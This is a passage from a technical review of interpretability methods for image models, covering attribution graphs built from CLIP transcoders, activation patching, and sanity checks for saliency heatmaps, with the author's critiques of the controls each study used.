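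To name the features, Ding and colleagues first had a chatbot list what was visible in each icon. They then checked which of these words best matched a feature's activity across many icons, excluding words for things missing from the icon they were tracing. Excluding those words ensures that the names fit the icon, so it can make a graph look more sensible than it is. A majority of three human reviewers agreed with 84.6% of the automatic decisions about whether a label described an appearance, an object, an abstract idea or text.

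In CLIP, most of the MassFlow was in the early and middle layers, with peaks in the first two and around the fifth and sixth. Features for colours and shapes had the largest share at every depth, while the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text grew gradually towards the output. This agrees with the order that Dorszewski and colleagues found by labelling neurons. It also shows that simple features in early layers still account for much of the credit when the target is abstract. Some routes came close to the meaning of the word early, moved away and then came back.

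Icons with written words produced a distinct pattern in CLIP. For an icon showing the word "bang", one route went from black strokes to bright, cartoon-like features, then to a feature for lettering, and then to the answer. DINOv2 also generally went from simple features to objects, but its routes through text were much weaker, which makes sense because only CLIP learned from captions.

To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers added random noise to the features along them. With the strongest noise, disturbing the features that carried a tenth of the MassFlow cut CLIP's probability for the correct word to about a quarter of its original value, and disturbing those that carried nine-tenths cut it to about a thirtieth. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the graph changed the probability by less than 1%.

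That contrast is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because about 95% of the features are inactive for any given image and a random selection probably contains mostly inactive ones. Disturbing features outside the graph that are as active as those in it would be a better control.

The features in the graph were also not enough on their own. When Ding and colleagues kept only those, CLIP did about as badly as with a random set of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the remaining features brought back about 50% of the original logit, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. If the percentage refers to all 589,824 transcoder features, the 4% they describe as a small addition would be more than 23,000 features, or about four-fifths of those active for a typical image. A graph contains 162 on average. Restoring all the features outside the graph without the graph's own did not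 recover the prediction, which is better evidence that the graph contains something the prediction depends on.

The method transfers directly to an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which has the same kinds of layers and a logit to start from, but the findings transfer less easily. Ding and colleagues chose words that have no direct appearance, so their graphs had to connect the image to the word through something else, whereas a classifier can recognise a husky by its appearance. Icons also lack the backgrounds of photographs, and DINOv2 has no classes, so the researchers had to construct targets for it, for example from the average activations of each word's icons. The gradual shift from colours to objects in both models is the result most likely to hold for ordinary classifiers.

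### Swapping activations between two images

Replacing activations with noise or zeros can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Activation patching avoids some of this by taking the replacement activation from another image. In the small network, we can compare the husky photograph with a copy with the ears painted out, so x = 0 and y = 1. We assume the malamute logit is 2 in both cases.

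| Run | A | B | Husky logit minus malamute logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky photograph | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ears painted out | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ears painted out, with A from the husky photograph | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ears painted out, with B from the husky photograph | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual measure of how much a patch restores:

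recovery = (patched difference − altered difference) / (original difference − altered difference)

For A, this is (1 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 2/3, and for B it is 1/3. Patching A restores 2 points of the logit, whereas setting A to zero in the original network lowered it by 3. The remaining point came from fur, which is in both pictures. Patching measures only the information that differs between the two images, so the choice of the second image determines what the experiment tests. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) describes patching between a photograph of a puppy and one of a goat in a model that answers questions about images. Those pictures may differ in background and pose as well as in the animal.

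Huang and Chang used simpler images to compare patching with probes. They took a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet classification and fine-tuned it to count black squares and rectangles, with every shape aligned to the patch grid. They then swapped single tokens between the model's runs on an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. In early layers, moving the extra shape's token into the run on the one-shape image changed the model's count from 1 to 2.

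In the middle layers, swapping the token of the shape that appears in both images produced the same change. The two versions of this token start from identical patches, so by the middle layers the token must have received information about the rest of the image. Swapping the class token changed the count only in the last layers, although a probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers. When the class token is swapped earlier, later blocks may overwrite it with information from the other tokens.

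By contrast, probes did poorly on the middle-layer shape tokens that changed the count. Each probe had only about 750 training images, so more data might have helped. The tokens also didn't carry a precise count. When the researchers moved a token from a three-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 but never reached 3. Counting is a different task from recognising objects, but the experiment shows that the layer where a probe succeeds can differ from the one where a change affects the answer.

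In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) applied patching to ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they used a copy in which an image generator had replaced the object with plausible background. They then went through the connections between attention heads, feed-forward layers and the output, replacing each connection's value with the one from the copy. They kept the replacement if the logit for the class hardly changed. In a ViT-B classifier, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to keep almost perfect accuracy on photographs of the chosen class. Faster methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients needed about ten times as many connections.

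This accuracy was measured only on photographs of one class, so a set of connections that always favoured "zebra" would do well on zebras. Two other results suggest that the connections are more specific. The connections for the two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with those for revolvers, and combining the connections for two classes let the network tell those classes apart. Different samples of photographs gave somewhat different connections for the same class, sharing 60% to 80% of the combined set. Żukowska and colleagues think the network has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class, so a single graph may describe only one of them.

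They also found connections in a version of CLIP that respond to misleading words printed on a photograph. When they suppressed the matching directions in those connections, large printed words fooled the model in 2.8% of cases instead of 39.1%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 1.2 percentage points. This supports Ding and colleagues' finding, made with a different method, that written words follow a separate route.

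### Removing pixels and randomising weights

A heatmap can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network's decision. The most direct check is to change the pixels with high scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a version that starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. If the scores are right, the class probability should rise quickly. But half-blurred photographs are unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may change for that reason alone.

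A test called ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from all the images and trains a new network on what remains. If the new network is just as accurate, the scoring method did not find the pixels that matter. Khakzar and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and on a set of bird photographs. Scores computed from neurons did much better than the same kinds of scores computed directly from pixels. The test can mislead, because the new network can learn to use evidence that the original did not use.

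*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), proposes testing heatmaps by keeping the image fixed and replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output backwards. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. A second test compares heatmaps from the trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

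| Method | How it works | Randomised weights | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | gradient of the class score for each pixel | passes | does poorly |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | adds up gradients from a baseline | passes | does poorly |
| Guided backpropagation | drops negative values on the way back | fails | does poorly |
| Deconvolution | also drops negative values on the way back | fails | not given |
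| Relevance propagation with positive contributions only | ignores contributions that lower a unit | fails | not given |
| Grad-CAM | adds up the last convolutional channels, weighted by their gradients | appears to pass | does well |
| Pathway gradient from Khakzar and colleagues | pixel gradient through the highest-contributing neurons | passes | about as well as Grad-CAM |

The result for Grad-CAM is uncertain because its very coarse heatmaps are hard to compare fairly with detailed ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, fails. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights.

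The failures all involve dropping negative values, which removes much of the information about how the weights combine, so the heatmap mostly reproduces strong patterns in the image. In the small network, suppose random weights change B's contribution to the logit from +1 to −1, so the logit falls from 4 to 2. Under ordinary relevance propagation, the ears' relevance falls from 4 to 0 and the fur's rises from 0 to 2. If only positive contributions are passed back, the ears' share falls only from 75% to 67%. MassFlow also drops negative connections, so it would be worth testing on a network with random weights.

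Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to project activations back into pixels, so its failure also weakens their evidence that successive layers detect edges, parts and objects. Later work on curve detectors and labelled neurons supports parts of the same account without relying on deconvolution.

Passing the randomisation test is less informative than failing it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that heatmaps of random noise pass, since they always change. The test also ranked methods differently from tests that hide parts of the image. Even a failure can depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects and trained networks to label one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the object that determined the label.

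### How closely the transcoders match the network

Transcoder graphs describe a replacement model, so before interpreting one, it is also worth checking that the replacement and the original model give the same answer for that image. Ding and colleagues replaced all twelve feed-forward layers of CLIP with transcoders, and its accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The top choice stayed the same for 90.2% of icons, but a graph for one of the others could explain a prediction that CLIP never made.

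On average, CLIP's transcoders accounted for 92% of the variation in the layers' outputs. The language-model transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained accounted for about 70% to 80%. But the CLIP transcoders could use 1,024 features at a time to reconstruct a vector of 768 numbers, while those that Yang and colleagues trained used 48 features for 2,560 numbers. Having so many features available makes a close match easier to achieve, so it is weaker evidence that the features correspond to separate steps in the network's own computation.
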